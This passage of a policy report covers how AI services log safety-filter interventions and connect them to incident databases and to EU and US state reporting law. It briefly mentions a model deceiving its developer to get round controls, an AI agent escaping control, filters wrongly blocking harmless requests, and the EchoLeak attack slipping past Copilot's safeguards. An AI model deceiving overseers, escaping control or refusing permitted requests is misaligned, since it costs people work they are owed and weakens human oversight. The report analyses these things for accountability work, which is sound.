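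A reason that someone writes afterwards is a particular threat to truth, because a later reader can't distinguish an accurate reason from an excuse. Brandes borrows a rule from US administrative law that the Supreme Court restated in 2020. An agency may later elaborate on its original reason, but it may not supply a new one. For an intervention log, this means that nobody should overwrite the filter's original code. A reviewer who disagrees with it adds a new entry with a date and a name.

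One of Brandes's checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, but a dishonest writer can evade it by entering an earlier time. A receipt from a transparency service is harder to fake because it uses someone else's clock to show that the record existed by a certain time.

### How staff respond to record-keeping

Filters write most rows in an intervention log, but people write the review codes and corrections. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the change positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described mass changes to records to make them fit performance targets, which staff reversed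 after the audit.

The respondents came from an online panel, most had five years' experience or less, and they described record-keeping in general rather than safety filters. The story about the audit comes from a single anonymous account. Still, a hash chain with an outside copy is good at catching a change that is later reversed, because both edits would leave a trace.

The survey also suggests a reason for the resistance. Forty-seven per cent of respondents said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. Some described colleagues as depressed or less active under this monitoring, and one spoke of an "Orwellian feeling". If a company ranks its reviewers by how rarely they choose "other" or overturn a filter, it gives them a motive to falsify the codes. It would be wiser not to use the log for such rankings.

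### Stored prompts and privacy

Prompts can contain medical details, company secrets and the names of people who never used the service. Kamimura therefore forbids storing the original prompt, so the record holds only its hash. This also keeps the log from becoming a collection of harmful material. An investigator who gets the prompt from the user can hash it and check whether the service recorded that hash.

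Nobody can check a reason code from a hash of the text. To decide whether "hacking" was the right label for Model A's 120 words, a reviewer has to read them. A company that wants to test its codes therefore has to keep some text, and it isn't clear whether the draft would allow that, even in a separate store.

Hashes also protect short texts poorly. Someone who suspects what a user typed can hash the guess and compare it with the hash in the log. A computer can try every ten-digit number within minutes, so a hash would not hide the engineer's phone number in the administrator's case. The log should record that the service masked a phone number and keep neither the number nor its hash. For prompts, Kamimura recommends limits on who can search the log, how fast and for how long. A company can also mix a secret key into the hash, which stops outsiders from testing guesses, but then an investigator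 needs the company's help to check a prompt.

Even without any text, a log can reveal a lot about users. Session IDs link a person's requests, and timestamps show when that person is awake or at work. The draft recommends replacing users' identities with pseudonyms and storing the list of real identities elsewhere. Personal data is hard to delete from a log that nobody can edit. The usual solution, which the draft also recommends, is to encrypt the data under its own key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted.

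Kamimura suggests keeping logs for at least six months for voluntary use, two years where the law requires logs, and five years for the highest assurance. These periods are in tension with the advice to limit retention as a defence against guessing. They are also in tension with two principles of data protection law that Chappidi and colleagues discuss: record only what the purpose needs, and keep it only as long as the purpose lasts. Ten of their respondents named privacy and consent rules as an obstacle to automatic record-keeping.

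A company can ease the conflict between auditing and privacy by keeping different parts of the record for different periods. Codes, times and versions contain little personal data, and auditors need them to compare years, so the company could keep them for five years. Prompts and stopped answers are far more sensitive, and reviewers need them only until they have drawn and coded their sample. Ninety days would be enough for a quarterly review if the reviewers sample every week, and the company could keep the text longer when an investigation is open.

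### The network administrator's record

The administrator's request now has its own record, alongside the three rows for the interventions. The new fields, again with invented values, show who wrote each entry, what else could confirm it, and how long the text is kept.

| Field | Whole request | Row 1: stopped midway | Row 2: rerouted | Row 3: masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written at | 14:02:10 on arrival; 14:02:24 for the outcome | 14:02:14 | 14:02:15 | 14:02:24 |
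| Written by | Entry server | Security filter | Routing software | Personal-data filter |
| Second record | Delivery log | Usage record: Model A wrote 120 words | Usage record: Model B answered | Delivery log: hash of the masked answer |
| Outside receipt | 14:03 and 14:04 | 14:04 | 14:04 | 14:04 |
| Later corrections | None | None | None | None |
| Text kept | Prompt, encrypted, until 1 February 2027 | The 120 words, encrypted, until 1 February 2027 | None | None |

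If the service had failed to log row 1, the usage record would still show 120 words from Model A that never reached the user, and an auditor who compared that record with the log would find the gap. If the entry server had never logged the request, the delivery log would contain an answer with no matching request. When somebody breaks into the office's file server a week later, the investigator can still read what Model A wrote, because the service kept the words it withheld from the user.

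Row 3 remains the hardest to check. The delivery log confirms that the user received the word PHONE, but once the service has deleted the number, nobody can prove that there was one.

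## Linking intervention logs to AI incident databases

The log has three rows for the network administrator's request. If someone breaks into the office's file server a week later, an incident database would have at most one entry, about the break-in, and only if the chat service's advice contributed to it.

An intervention log records what a service stopped or changed, while the AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection of AI incidents, indexes "harms or near harms" that AI systems have caused in the real world. Most blocks lead to neither a harm nor a near harm. For example, if a filter blocks a nurse's question about overdoses and the nurse looks up the answer elsewhere, there is no incident to index.

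Many incidents also involve no block. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the 148 entries added to the database from May to July 2026. Of these, 27 involve scams and impersonation, 19 involve errors in court filings and other formal documents, such as invented citations, and 18 involve robotaxis, delivery robots and other machines. Robotaxis have no chat filter, and filters for harmful content are not designed to catch invented court cases.

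A single database entry can also correspond to thousands of log rows. Incident 1585 is a report that automated moderation on the chat platform Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, so the interventions were themselves the incident. A ratio of incidents to blocks therefore means very little.

### What the databases contain

Entries in the AI Incident Database were numbered up to 1618 by the end of July 2026. Anyone can submit a report, and the editors combine news reports about the same event into one entry. The database hosts several classification schemes, none of which covers every entry. It has more than one because its founders assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

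The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which listed about 19,011 entries in mid-November 2026. In the OECD's terms, an *incident* has led to harm, directly or indirectly, while a *hazard* could plausibly lead to an incident.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Fields | Who codes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
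| CSET (AI Incident Database) | Type of harm, who suffered it, sector, place | 70 | Two people separately, then peer review | Nearly 300 incidents |
| GMF (AI Incident Database) | The system's goal, its technology, the technical cause of failure | 18 | Specialists | 188 incidents in 2024 |
| MIT (AI Incident Database) | Risk domain and subdomain; whether a human or an AI caused it, on purpose or not, before or after release | 5 | A language model | 988 incidents |
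| OECD monitor | Harm type, severity, people affected, industry, country and others | 27 | Language models | About 19,011 incidents and hazards |

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, did the most careful coding, but it applied its scheme only from June 2022 to June 2024. News reports rarely explain why a system failed, so specialists who use the GMF scheme (short for goals, methods and failures) mark each label as "known" or "potential". Of the labels for the first 41 incidents described in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022), 51% were "potential".

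Machine coding covers more entries but carries over any flaws in the reports. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* re-codes the AI Incident Database's reports, adding severity scores for ten kinds of harm and a confidence rating. Because both use the same reports, combining their totals would count the same events twice.

The OECD monitor takes all its entries from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, one language model filters out unrelated events, a larger one classifies the rest as incidents or hazards, and a third writes the labels from three articles. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry. Duplicates also occur within a single day, as with two entries dated 12 November 2026 about suspected cheating with AI glasses in South Korea's tax accountant exam.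 The hazard label is also very broad, and one hazard from that day is a German start-up raising $30 million for military drone software.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts public submissions and includes events that could cause harm but haven't. Its numbering had passed 1,390 by January 2025. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two incident databases and questions some of their entries. One AIAAIC entry, about the ethics of some authors and how journals screen papers, doesn't meet the OECD's definition of an incident.

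None of these collections can show whether harm is rising or falling. The AI Incident Database added 109 entries from February to April 2026 and 148 in the next three months, but its editor had been searching Balkan news sources for older cases, and then did the same for Kosovo. TIME reported that incidents in the database rose 50% year on year from 2022 to 2024, partly because media coverage increased. The OECD found that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

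### Proposals for a standard report

In the OECD's proposal for a common report, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), Perset, Aranda and Rispal began with 88 criteria from four existing sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, its portal for product recalls and its scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four, then added 19 that they judged essential. Seven of the resulting 29 are mandatory:

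- title
- description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The date and the system's name and version are optional. That makes it easier for the public to file reports, but a report without either can't be matched to a log. The framework also has no field for what a safety filter did. The nearest value is "failure to act", which applies when an AI system doesn't detect or respond to a problem it should have handled.

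*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) also starts from existing databases and adds fields for causes, severity and types of harm. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) sets out what compulsory reports should contain, including technical data, and proposes that they also cover near misses.

Sidhu and colleagues compared the OECD's framework with CSET's proposals and the European Commission's draft forms, and wrote a template to fill the gaps they found. The template requires the model version. For each date and quantity, the reporter marks the answer as known, estimated or unknown, and can correct it in a follow-up report under the same incident number. These options suit incidents involving AI services, because the first person to report one is often a user who can't see the log. The template still has only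 an optional text box for safeguards, shared with "known limitations".

There is little evidence on whether people would fill in any of these forms consistently. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which presents a scheme for security incidents, reports a test in which three people coded the same five incidents. The coders disagreed most about harm, and two of them had much less background than the third. Five incidents are too few for a reliable rate, but the disagreement about harm is a concern because harm is the most obvious field that logs and incident databases share.

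A log's harm field only partly matches the OECD's harm types, because the field describes content, such as "hacking", while the OECD's types describe effects, such as physical, psychological or economic harm. A blocked answer about hacking has had no effect yet. A company's crosswalk should therefore map its harms to MIT's subdomains, which include "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" and "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", and leave the OECD's harm type blank until someone knows what happened.

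### Fields that connect the two

An investigator usually starts with a harm and works back to the log. The table shows what information the log must contain and where that information can go in the OECD's framework.

| Log field | What it tells the investigator | Place in the OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model and system version | Which system gave the answer | Name and version (optional) |
| Rule and version | What the service was supposed to do that day | None |
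| Detector, version, score and threshold | Whether a filter noticed the problem | None |
| Action code | What the service did about it | None; "actions taken" covers the response to the incident |
| Time | Which events came before the harm | Date of first known occurrence (optional) |
| Request and conversation IDs | Which events belong together | None |
| Later outcome | Whether anyone was harmed | Severity and harm type (mandatory) |

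Despite these gaps, a company can still file a useful report by attaching log rows as supporting material. But nobody can search the collected reports for details such as whether a filter had flagged the conversation.

The administrator's log gains a conversation ID, the later outcome and the model version in every row. A request ID covers only one instruction, but harm may develop over weeks of conversation, so the service needs a conversation ID and a pseudonym for the user. It should leave both out of any public report. The later outcome might be "none known", "complaint", "reversed on appeal", "reported harm" or "confirmed harm". Staff should add it as a new dated entry, like any other correction.

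The incident's number belongs in a separate table that links incidents to conversations, because one incident can involve thousands of conversations, as at Discord, and one conversation can be part of two incidents. Each link should record a label for how the service responded (missed, wrong, ineffective or worked as intended), the name of the person who chose the label, and the date.

Ezell and colleagues add that developers should keep change logs for the model, its training and the software around it. If an incident begins the day after an update, the change log is the first thing to check.

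### Incident 1535

Incident 1535 in the AI Incident Database concerns a Montreal web developer who died by suicide in July 2025. According to its title, OpenAI "allegedly failed to intervene" in ChatGPT conversations before the death. The title doesn't indicate whether any filter had flagged the conversations. The entries in the table are invented and don't describe this case, but they show how a full log could distinguish between the possible explanations.

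| Entries in the log | What probably went wrong | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The self-harm detector ran and found nothing, but reviewers see clear signs in the text | Missed: the detector didn't recognise them | The detector's version and other conversations it checked |
| "Annotated only", with a score of 0.62 and a threshold of 0.80 | Missed: the threshold was too high | Who set the threshold, and on what evidence |
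| "Warning added" five times, each with the outcome "full answer" | Ineffective: the user saw a helpline number and the harmful answers continued | The rule that allowed a warning to be the only response |
| "Rerouted", but the second model gave the same kind of answer | Ineffective: the switch changed nothing | The second model's training and instructions |
| "Blocked before output", on a message that asked for help | Wrong: the service turned away somebody it should have answered | The detector's false positives on similar messages |

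A log of interventions and detections lacks information needed for the first explanation. A detector that finds nothing creates no row, so an investigator can't distinguish it from one that somebody had switched off. The record for the whole request should therefore list the detectors that ran, including those that found nothing.

To check the third explanation, a reviewer needs the conversation ID to connect the five warnings. Each warning might look like a reasonable response on its own, and the reviewer can see that they weren't working only by reading them in sequence.

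Investigators also need to know which version of the rule applied. The head of ChatGPT described the rerouting of emotional conversations in September 2025, two months after the death. An investigator has to judge July's conversations by July's policy, which may not have called for rerouting. If the service followed a policy that was too weak, the log would contain no error, and the finding would concern the policy. Investigators also cannot use a log to prove that a different response would have prevented a death.

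Time is a more practical obstacle. The database added this entry at least ten months after the death. A company that deletes conversation text after 90 days would no longer have the conversation, unless it had received a complaint or lawsuit before then. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Such a schedule makes sense for privacy, but it makes missed interventions harder to investigate, because conversations the filter misses are not marked for longer storage and are deleted sooner than those it catches.

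Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer in settings where incidents are more likely or more serious, even when nobody has reported one. For a chat service, that could mean keeping a random sample of conversations about health or distress, whether or not a filter acted. The sample wouldn't include every case that later matters, but it would show how often the filter misses similar cases.

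Discord's wrongful bans would be marked "reversed on appeal" in the outcome field when users appealed successfully, and a search for the detector's version would show whether the bans had a common cause.

### Near misses

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), the founding paper of the AI Incident Database, draws on aviation, where an accident involves loss of life or substantial damage and an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of one. The aviation industry analyses and archives both. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, which McGregor attributes to better safety systems and training as well as to reporting.

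Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses, and many policy definitions, including the one that triggers reports under the EU's AI Act, require actual harm. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that waiting for severe failures is inefficient and unsafe, and that companies should collect near misses through channels that are easy to use and protect the people who report. Blocked outputs look like an obvious source of near misses, since services already log them.

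The objection to counting blocks as near misses is that filters often block harmless content. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is dangerous. Its filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. That gives 950 correct blocks and 99,990 mistaken ones, so less than 1% of the blocks involve dangerous requests. If the company halves the rate of mistaken blocks, the total falls by about half, even though the number of dangerous requests stays the same. A regulator who treated the total as a count of near misses would mostly be measuring how often the filter blocks harmless requests.

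These figures are invented, but the steep fall in Anthropic's biology fallbacks after its August update shows that the problem is real. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that staff who must check large numbers of alerts become overloaded, and a regulator that received a report of every block would be overloaded too.

The objection defeats raw counts, but a company could still report a small, reviewed subset. A block should count as a near miss if it meets three conditions:

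1. A reviewer has read the content and confirmed that it was dangerous.
2. The possible harm was severe, such as death or an attack on a hospital's computers.
3. Only one safeguard was left, or part of the content got through.

The action code helps show whether the third condition is met. "Withheld" is strong evidence because the answer was already complete, while "blocked before output" is weaker because the model might have refused anyway. Stopping Model A in the administrator's case wouldn't qualify, since the filter rated the severity as medium and the question looks like ordinary maintenance.

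Some near misses involve no blocked output. None of Copilot's safeguards caught the EchoLeak attack, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Collecting only blocked outputs would have missed this case, so a reporting scheme must also accept reports from researchers and users.

Companies have a reason not to take part, because the one that reports most honestly looks the most dangerous. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on work by Chatzipanagiotis, who argues that the EU should follow aviation in protecting reporters from liability and using independent investigators. When operators, regulators and investigators aren't separate, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. However, a person harmed by a chatbot may need the same records to bring a claim, so the liability protection should cover the report but leave the underlying log available to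 a court.

### When a cluster should open an investigation

A single event justifies an investigation if it is a confirmed severe harm, or if confirmed dangerous content reached a user after the last safeguard failed. Most reason codes are informative only in groups, so a company needs to decide in advance how large a group must be to justify an investigation.

When the week's log rows are grouped by harm, each conversation should count once, even if someone retries a blocked request 40 times in it.

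Investigators should compare a week's count with that of a normal week, using the same model and detector versions and adjusting for traffic. If "self-harm" normally accounts for 20 conversations a week and they occur independently, a week with 35 or more will happen by chance about once in 670 weeks. A company that checks 14 harms of that size every week makes 728 checks a year, so a limit of 35 would give it about one false alarm a year. The true number will be higher because conversations aren't fully independent; a news story can prompt many people to ask the same thing.

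An overnight jump may have a mundane cause, such as a new detector version or a changed threshold. The side-by-side run described earlier would show this. The company should do that run before dismissing the jump, because an update can also introduce a real fault.

Reading the blocked conversations can show whether a rise in blocks comes from more dangerous requests or more filter mistakes. Suppose a filter blocks 20 conversations in a normal week, and reviewers find that 12 of those blocks are justified. This week it blocks 50. If 30 are justified, dangerous requests have more than doubled, and investigators should look for the cause. If only 12 are justified, the number of dangerous requests hasn't changed but mistaken blocks have risen from 8 to 38, so investigators should start with the filter.

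Nobody has tested these limits on a real log. Rare harms need a different rule: if "indiscriminate weapons" normally produces one case every few months, reviewers should read every case. The company should also check any sudden fall in cases, because a detector that has stopped working would cause one. With an average of 20 cases a week, a week with seven or fewer is even less likely than a week with 35 or more.

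Sidhu and colleagues recommend merging duplicate alerts to protect staff from overload, but they would forbid any rule that hides severe alerts or new kinds of anomaly. They would also have companies recalibrate their thresholds on a schedule and after every major change.

Tests based on reason codes will not find harm that the filters missed, so complaints should have their own trigger for searching the log. If two unconnected users describe the same kind of dangerous answer, that is enough reason to search, even if every code count is normal. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Many of those were probably technical faults, so the share for harmful answers could be quite different.

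## Turning logs into reports for regulators

The AI laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois impose no general duty to report how many answers a filter blocked. Most of their reporting duties concern deaths, attacks on infrastructure and other severe harm. The EU's rules on everyday moderation cover what users post, which is different from what a model writes. The service in the network administrator's case would not have to report any of its three interventions to these governments.

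The logs are still useful to regulators, because a company needs the same fields to explain a serious incident or prove that a safeguard works. One California law also requires companies to report the number of times they make one kind of intervention, referral to a crisis line.

### Severe incidents under three US state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to companies that train the largest AI models. The three laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm summary *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but their deadlines differ. California gives a company 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". New York will allow 72 hours once its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also sets a 72-hour deadline, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists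 its law as effective on the same day. A company that operates in all three states will in practice have 72 hours.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
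- A catastrophic risk becomes real. This means that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, by giving expert help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

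A filter that blocks a nerve gas recipe prevents the harm, so the block is not an incident under any of these definitions. The break-in at the administrator's office would also fall far short of them, even if Model A had answered in full.

A model can deceive its developer without harming anyone, so a log might be the first place the deception shows up. Reviewers could use OpenAI's codes for agents that move or destroy data without permission to find possible cases. They would then have to establish that the model had deceived its developer, because none of those codes records deception.

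The reports are short. New York's form has four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*: the event's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. A company could fill in all four without reason codes, though it would need the log to support its description.

The reporting deadline depends on when the developer found out about an incident, which a log can't show if it records only when events happened. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Suppose a hospital tells a developer at 09:00 on 1 March that a patient died after an AI agent escaped its operator's control, and a reviewer confirms this from the log at 15:00 on 2 March. The report is due at 09:00 on 4 March if the hospital's message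 was enough, or at 15:00 on 5 March if it took the review to establish the facts. The table that links incidents to conversations should include both times, so that a regulator can decide which one started the 72 hours.

Illinois's audits may cover some routine blocking. From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. If a developer promises a filter against biological weapons in its framework, the auditor will want evidence that the filter ran. The law gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, and the log's rule, detector, version and threshold fields would be among the most useful. The auditor must also describe any material deviation from the framework. A week with the filter switched off would probably count, but the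 auditor could see it only in a log that lists which detectors ran on each request. Because the framework covers catastrophic risks, the auditor has little reason to examine rows coded "self-harm" or "fraud".

### Logs and incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A general chat service normally isn't high-risk, but the same model would be if an employer used it to rank job applicants.

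Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A block by a safety filter is probably the kind of event Article 12 covers, but the Act doesn't prescribe a code for it, so "blocked: policy" might be enough to comply.

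These duties were to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, because the technical standards were late. It also removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for companies' plans to monitor high-risk systems after release. The Commission will instead publish a voluntary template by September 2027. This gives companies more freedom but makes their records more likely to differ.

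Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider of a high-risk system has 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Even a well-intentioned company could break this rule by retraining a filter the morning after an incident, before notifying them.

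The Omnibus left Article 73 in place but postponed the section that classifies systems as high-risk, so the Article 73 duty appears to cover no systems before December 2027.

Article 55, which already applies, separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not address this duty. The voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its deadlines resemble Article 73's, with five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen weights.

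The code's reporting requirements match the contents of an intervention log more closely than those of any of the laws. A signatory's report should include the chain of events, the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind those outputs, and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. It should also include related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. A company could take most of this from the log's action, detector, score and threshold fields, the stored text, and the reviewed near misses. A single death can be a serious incident in the EU, whereas the Illinois threshold for harmful expert advice is more than 50 people. A case like Incident 1535, in which a user died after conversations with ChatGPT, might therefore qualify for a report in the EU but not in Illinois.

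However, the code isn't binding. The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and adds that signing one does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act, although companies may rely on an approved code to show that they comply.

The Omnibus also added a rule to the Act that can make a product's legality depend on ordinary filters. The rule, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if this outcome is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no adequate safeguards. The Omnibus lists refusal training, output controls and filters as examples of safeguards, which should "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" such images. The ban doesn't require a count of blocked images, and a high count wouldn't prove much, since a filter that blocks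 a million requests can still miss a thousand. To show that its safeguards work, a provider would need both the log and a test of what the filter missed. xAI would have needed both to show that its January restrictions on Grok worked.

### Whether the Digital Services Act covers a model's answers

The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT is now a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The extra duties apply by January 2027. Two features of the Act's wording suggest that OpenAI will not soon have to send users a statement of reasons whenever ChatGPT blocks an answer.

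Article 17, which requires the statements, applies to *hosting services*, meaning services that store information at a user's request. The DSA defines a search engine separately, as an intermediary service that lets users input queries, so the search engine designation doesn't bring ChatGPT under Article 17. But ChatGPT also stores users' conversations, and that part of it may be a hosting service.

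The larger obstacle is that Article 17, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers restrictions imposed because "the information provided by the recipient of the service" is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The recipient is the user, who provides the prompt and any uploaded files. The model provides the answer, so a filter that stops, masks or reroutes it doesn't restrict anything the user provided.

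Some neighbouring cases come out differently:

| What the service does | Does Article 17 apply? |
|---|---|
| Blocks, masks or reroutes a model's answer | No. The user did not provide the answer. |
| Refuses one prompt | Probably not. The user provided the prompt, but can still see it and go on using the service. |
| Bars a user from a whole subject because of past prompts | Arguably. Article 17 covers suspending a service "in whole or in part". |
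| Suspends an account because of its prompts | Probably, if the chat service counts as hosting. |
| Disables a link to a conversation that a user has shared | Yes. The user published it, even though the model wrote half of it. |

A court could read "in part" more broadly and treat every refused prompt as a small suspension. That would produce an enormous number of statements under a law whose drafters had posts and accounts in mind. Even then, few would reach the EU database, because only *online platforms* have to file there. Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)* defines a platform as a service that spreads users' information to the public, which a private chat doesn't do.

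ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) could still give outsiders access to intervention data. Such a search engine must assess and reduce the risks that its service poses to minors, mental well-being and elections, among other things. It must also submit to an independent audit and give vetted researchers data. The number of self-harm interventions, with the outcome of each, would be obvious evidence for the risk assessment. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT has 159.1 million search users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. They argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its assessment. If the Commission disagrees, OpenAI could leave out most of the conversations in which its filters act.

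This question matters more under the Omnibus, which makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the first step in checking an AI system that is part of a very large search engine. The AI Office still keeps its own powers to investigate.

### What the harmonised DSA reports count

Companies covered by the DSA also publish totals, using the European Commission's common templates. The Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* required companies to start collecting data in the new form on 1 July 2025, with the first harmonised reports due in early 2026.

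The templates have a quantitative part and a qualitative part. In the first, companies fill in spreadsheets with the number of government orders, notices from users and decisions they took on their own initiative. They break these own-initiative decisions down by category, by how they detected the content and by the restriction they applied, using the same categories as the EU's database of statements. In the second, they explain what they use automated tools for and how they guard against mistakes. Intervention logs would benefit from the templates' rule for empty cells, which is to leave a cell blank if it doesn't apply and enter zero if it applies but nothing happened.

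OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how the company filled in the templates for ChatGPT, its search function, custom versions of ChatGPT called GPTs, its developer forum and the video generator Sora. Several of its choices affect what the totals mean:

- OpenAI counts actions separately. If it removes an item and closes the account, the report shows two actions for one piece of content.
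- It files warnings under "suspension" of the service. If it sent 900 warnings and suspended 100 users, a reader would see 1,000 suspensions.
- It sorts notices by what the user alleged. If a user reports violence and the reviewer finds self-harm, the notice stays under violence, while OpenAI acts on the self-harm.
- It calculates the median response time for a category from the medians of its subcategories, without weighting them.

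The unweighted median can be badly misleading. Suppose a category has three subcategories, one with 900 notices and a median of 1 hour, and two with five notices each and medians of 40 and 60 hours. The published figure would be 40 hours, even though OpenAI handled nearly half of the notices within one hour. To its credit, OpenAI discloses all these choices, so a careful reader can allow for them.

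The actions that OpenAI describes do not include refused answers. Its report for 2024 lists closed accounts, disabled links to shared conversations, blocked search results, restricted GPTs and deleted forum posts. For every action it took on its own initiative, OpenAI relied on its terms, not the law. The cover letter for 2025 also describes actions against users and their content. Leaving out refused answers is consistent with the DSA, which defines content moderation as action on information that users provide.

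The law also requires companies to indicate how accurate their automated tools are. In 2024 OpenAI reported that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on a measure that combines precision and recall. That figure doesn't give the model's error rate. To correct a published count, a regulator would need the model's precision and recall for each category.

### Crisis referrals as a reported number

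California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers *companion chatbots*, AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to a crisis service. As enacted, the law requires operators to report each year, from 1 July 2027, how many referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year. The reports go to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data.

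The first report will therefore cover 2026. An operator that hadn't started counting by January may be unable to reconstruct the number, particularly if it deletes conversations after 30 or 90 days.

The count of crisis referrals can't be taken directly from the action codes, because none of the eleven corresponds to a referral. If the service adds a helpline number below an otherwise unchanged answer, the code is "warning added". If it shows the number in place of an answer, the code is "withheld" or "blocked before output". If the model mentions the helpline in its own refusal, the code is "declined", but only if the service detects such refusals, and it isn't obvious that the law's "notification" includes text the model generates. A separate yes-or-no field for crisis referrals would identify them in the first two cases and make the uncertainty in the third visible.

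The law requires operators to report the number of notices, so 10,000 referrals could mean that 10,000 people saw one notice each or that 2,000 people saw five each. Five notices in one conversation may mean that the first four didn't help. An operator with conversation IDs could publish both the number of notices and the number of conversations in which they appeared. The total also doesn't show whether the referrals went to the right people. A detector that flags every nurse who asks about overdoses will produce a high total that makes the operator seem responsible.

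### What companies publish voluntarily

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports that from January to June 2026 the company received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI also sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. The page gives no figure for blocked outputs, in total or by category. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the company's enforcement actions. It covers accounts, warnings, shared content and search results, but also leaves out refusals.

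Anthropic's transparency hub has a similar focus. Its figures include banned accounts, appeals, child-safety reports and government requests, but none of these counts blocked answers. The closest Anthropic has come to publishing such a count is a handful of figures for Claude Fable 5, such as the share of sessions without a fallback (95%). These figures are useful, but they cover one model and aren't broken down by reason.

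Both companies evidently have the data. Anthropic bills refusals differently by category, so it must know how many fall into each. Publishing the counts could help people looking for gaps in the filters, although they would learn very little from a yearly total for "bio". A company may be more worried that it will look worse than rivals that publish nothing.

### The objection to categories set by the state

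A legislature could require every company to report such figures using the same list of harms. In the US, the constitutional protection of free speech is an obstacle to such a law, because it limits the government's power to compel speech as well as suppress it.

California's 2022 law AB 587 required large social media companies to report twice a year on five categories: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. Companies had to state whether their terms of service defined each category, and how many items they had flagged and acted on in each. X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued the state.

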